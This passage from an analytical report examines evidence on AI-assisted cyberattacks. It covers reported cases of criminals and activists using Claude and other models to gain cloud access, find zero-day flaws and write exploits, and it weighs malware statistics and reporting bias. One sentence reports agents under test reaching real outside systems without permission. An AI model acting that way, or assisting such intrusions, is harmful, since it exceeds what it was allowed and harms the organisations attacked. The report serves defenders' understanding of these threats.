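A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, criminals linked to a group called ShinyHunters started with a single stolen access token, a digital key that works in place of a password, and had full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment about three hours later. As in Sysdig's case, they started with a genuine credential and didn't have to break in.

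In another case, a French-speaking activist attacked political parties, media organisations and their software suppliers, and gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. That is a higher proportion than in the espionage campaign, but it is weak evidence that the models had improved, because the two campaigns had very different targets and operators.

After a method worked against one AI company, a third attacker tried it on about 30 others within roughly four days, with small changes for each target. This is close to the test of transfer that researchers haven't run, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of these attacks succeeded. The attacker mainly wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen ways to get it, all of which failed.

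None of these attackers used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The cases therefore show what people achieved with weaker ones.

### Flaws that nobody had reported

The attacks so far mostly relied on stolen logins, weak passwords or known flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, describes criminals who had an exploit for a zero-day, a previously unknown flaw, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. The flaw let an attacker skip the second step of a two-step login, but the attacker still needed a valid username and password for the first.

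Google Threat Intelligence Group has high confidence that a model helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doesn't believe they used Google's own model, Gemini. As with Sysdig, the evidence of a model's involvement is in the code, which contained long textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score for the flaw. The invented score didn't affect the exploit, because that text doesn't change what the code does.

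The criminals planned to use the exploit against many targets at once. Google's researchers think they may have prevented this by discovering the exploit, and they worked with the tool's makers to fix the vulnerability. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with the exploit's use. These explanations could both be true, and they make this a poor example of a successful attack, since an operation can fail even when its exploit works.

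The flaw arose because a developer had added an exception that contradicted the rest of the program's logic. The group says that leading models are good at finding such mistakes because they can compare what a developer intended with what the code does. It also says that the models struggle with the complex permission rules of large organisations, so success with this flaw doesn't imply success in a cloud account.

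Anthropic's September report describes two related cases. In one, a French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites, and the exploit worked on at least four victims' sites. The case is good evidence that a generated exploit can work in more than one real environment, although four installations of the same program may differ much less than four cloud accounts.

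In the other case, a group of Chinese-speaking operators ran Claude almost continuously to look for flaws in security products, and one of their workflows produced more than a dozen "possible" unknown flaws in a month. The group confirmed several flaws in its own laboratory and tried to exploit the same kinds of product at government organisations. Anthropic doesn't report whether those attempts succeeded, so the case shows only that the exploits worked in a laboratory.

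### Twelve samples out of 405

A count of malware at first seems to be the strongest evidence against all these cases. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 malware files with some connection to AI and found only 12 of them (3%) on computers that Palo Alto Networks protects. A separate search of network records found about 15 to 20. Unit 42 reports that the company's products blocked every attempted delivery to a customer.

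The 3% isn't a success rate, because most of the other files were probably never meant to attack anyone. The largest category was demonstrations by researchers. Another came from companies testing their own defences, and a third was ordinary malware with the name of an AI product attached. Unit 42 doesn't say how many files were in each category. If 350 of the files were never meant for a real victim, then 12 of the remaining 55, or 22%, reached a customer.

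The 12 files also do not amount to 12 attacks by AI-written code. Seven were versions of one ransomware program, FunkSec, which researchers think a model partly wrote. The most widespread file was a fake recipe application that reached more than 50 organisations, and Unit 42 included it because it posed as an AI product. It counts as one file, the same as a file that reached one computer.

The age of the data is a more serious problem. Unit 42 published the analysis in August 2026, but its records from customers' computers cover December 2024 to June 2025, before any of the attacks described so far in this section. The analysis therefore can't support Unit 42's conclusion that malware authors have "not to date" managed to use AI to get past real defences.

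Unit 42 also sees only its own company's customers, who pay for protection and may be harder to attack than most. It searched for malware files, but an attack through a cloud provider's own services may never place one on a customer's computer. The November intrusion that Sysdig reported consisted largely of requests to AWS, so Unit 42 probably would not have counted it.

The analysis shows that the number of AI-related samples in public collections greatly exaggerates how many attackers are using them. It doesn't show whether the code works, because a demonstration that nobody has used against a victim might work perfectly, and a file that reached a customer's computer might have failed even without the security software.

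In 2026, agents under test reached real outside systems without permission, including systems that nobody had prepared as targets. Attack code written by language models can therefore work outside artificial environments, but we can't tell from a few incidents how often it would work against other systems.

### Which attacks come to light

Incident reports can't provide that rate either, because they aren't a fair sample of attacks. Victims have little reason to publicly report a failed attack, and they may not recognise one among the many refused requests in their logs. Successful attacks can also be missing, because the owner may not notice an attacker who copies data without setting off an alarm.

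The two gaps push the apparent success rate in opposite directions. If p is the true success rate, s is the share of successes that become public and f is the share of failures that do, then:

success rate among public cases = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Public reports can make attacks look more or less successful than they are, depending on which attacks become public. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks succeed, a true success rate of 10%. If 20% of the successes and 1% of the failures become public, readers see 20 successes and 9 failures, an apparent success rate of 69%. If successes mostly go unnoticed and failures set off alarms, 2% of the successes and 5% of the failures might become public. Readers would then see 2 successes and 45 failures, an apparent success rate of about 4%.

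Few reports even state how many targets an attacker tried:

| Case | Targets tried | Reported successes | How the case came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | About 30 | "A handful" | Anthropic detected the activity |
| AWS account, November 2025 | Not reported | One account | Sysdig observed the intrusion |
| FortiGate firewalls, 2026 | Not reported | More than 600 firewalls | The attacker left files exposed |
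| Political groups and media, 2026 | 42 | At least 14 | Anthropic detected the activity |

The information in the last column also affects what the cases can show. AWS learned about its attacker's failures only because the attacker was careless, and more careful attackers may also be more capable. Anthropic can see both failures and successes, but only for people it catches. Its larger analysis, of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, still leaves out everyone who avoided detection or used another company's model. Anthropic says in its September report that the cases there are the most notable ones, not typical misuse.

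Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen attackers test generated exploits on practice systems before using them on victims. Code that fails there does not appear in incident reports, so the code defenders see has already passed one round of testing.

The companies that publish these reports also have commercial interests. Sysdig, Palo Alto Networks and Google sell security products, and Anthropic has a reason to show that it can detect misuse of its model. Their accounts may still be accurate, but outsiders usually can't check them because the victims are anonymous and the full logs are private.

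Investigators often recognise generated code by its mistakes. An invented account number, a missing repository and a made-up severity score all helped them identify a model's work. Correct generated code may look just like a person's, so the known cases may make generated code seem less reliable than it is. Brucato and Clark expect such mistakes to become rarer as models improve, which would also make the models' involvement harder to detect.
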